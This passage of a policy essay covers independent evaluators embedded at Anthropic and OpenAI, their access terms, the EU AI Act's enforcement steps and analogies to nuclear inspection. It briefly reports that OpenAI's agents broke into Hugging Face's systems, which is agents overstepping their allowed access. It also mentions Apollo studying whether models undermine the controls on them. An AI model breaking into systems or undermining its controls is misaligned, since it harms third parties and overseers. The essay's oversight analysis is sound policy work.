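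On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months, so they can follow a model through training, whereas ordinary testers see only the finished product.

Both companies then worried about what the evaluators might take away or publish. Reuters's sources said that as late as 5 October the companies were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. The negotiators also discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions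 and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows evaluators the evidence and has them publish reasoned conclusions.

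OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. METR will study models' behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring during its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Apollo Research will place six people there for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's terms are:

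- It can see relevant code, data and training results, and can question unfinished versions of models.
- Its access covers agreed claims, models and periods.
- It can speak only to employees whom OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names.
- OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable.
- Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence that Apollo publishes to support them.

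An outsider cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. As a partial remedy, OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention must similarly report how well the host cooperated.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's earlier pledge. He noted that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. He is right that selected interviews and scoped files give evaluators less access than an employee would normally have, but these are pilots, and the companies could widen them.

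An investigation earlier in the year shows how much evaluators depend on a company's goodwill. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them a fuller set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after the evaluators had pointed out gaps. The evaluators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received, but said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report.

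Employees may be cautious too. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Verifiers would rely on such people to detect research that leaves no trace in a data centre.

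### The European Commission's powers

European officials do not depend on an invitation. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in the European market, including American and Chinese ones. The act lets it proceed in steps:

1. It can request documents and information from the company.
2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the source code.
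3. It can require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.
4. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit is €1.2 billion.

The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code. It excludes AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, much as Euratom excluded French weapons work. It also excludes research and testing on models before a company puts them on the market, so it gives the Commission no general right to search a laboratory for secret projects.

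For an American company, the Commission is a friendly foreign inspector, and the company can avoid it by leaving the European market. A Soviet ministry did not have that option, because it could not have moved its mines. The act therefore tests whether companies will show their secrets to foreign officials in return for customers, which is easier to accept than showing them to a military rival.

### The objections by ground

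| Objector | What it objected to | Main ground | Nearest Soviet ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese internet regulator, 2025 | Possible tracking and shutdown functions in chips | Espionage and sabotage | Strategic |
| Chinese foreign ministry, 2026 | American licences for chips in third countries | Sovereignty; lost development | Legal and economic |
| US government, 2025–2026 | International control of AI | Sovereignty; keeping its lead | Legal; none for the lead |
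| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Unrestricted publication by evaluators | Trade secrets; misuse | None |

Vyshinsky feared that inspectors would find targets for bombers. The Chinese regulator worried about the security of users' networks and data, but a rival could also use a record of where chips are to identify the most important buildings. The strategic objection to inspection therefore applies well to AI verification, including in American data centres.

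Anthropic's and OpenAI's objections are closer to those West Germany and Japan raised in the negotiations over nuclear safeguards. Like those two governments, the companies have so far objected more to the terms of access than to access itself.

### Access for one's own officials and access for a rival

Chinese and American AI companies already open some of their work to outsiders at home. China is closed to foreign inspectors, but its rules of August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to cooperate with inspections by Chinese officials and explain the sources of their training data and how their algorithms work. Chinese regulators can probably compel more disclosure than METR and Apollo can, because American companies have been choosing which evaluators to admit and negotiating the contracts they work under.

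A company takes less risk by admitting its own government's inspectors, because they answer to the same state and usually want its industry to succeed. A rival government would distrust their reports for the same reason. Just as the Americans in 1947 would not have accepted a Soviet judge's word that a closed valley contained no mine, the Chinese government has little reason to accept METR's word about an American model.

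Domestic inspection could still make foreign inspection easier. Under nuclear safeguards, each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material and the IAEA checks them independently. AI regulators could likewise keep registers of chips and training runs for foreign verifiers to sample later. None of the arrangements of 2025 and 2026 gives a rival state the right to sample such records.

Military systems are the hardest case for access demands. According to Bessent, the Shenzhen agreement concerns human control of military decisions. To check compliance, each side would have to examine the other's command systems, and neither government has offered to allow this. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems.
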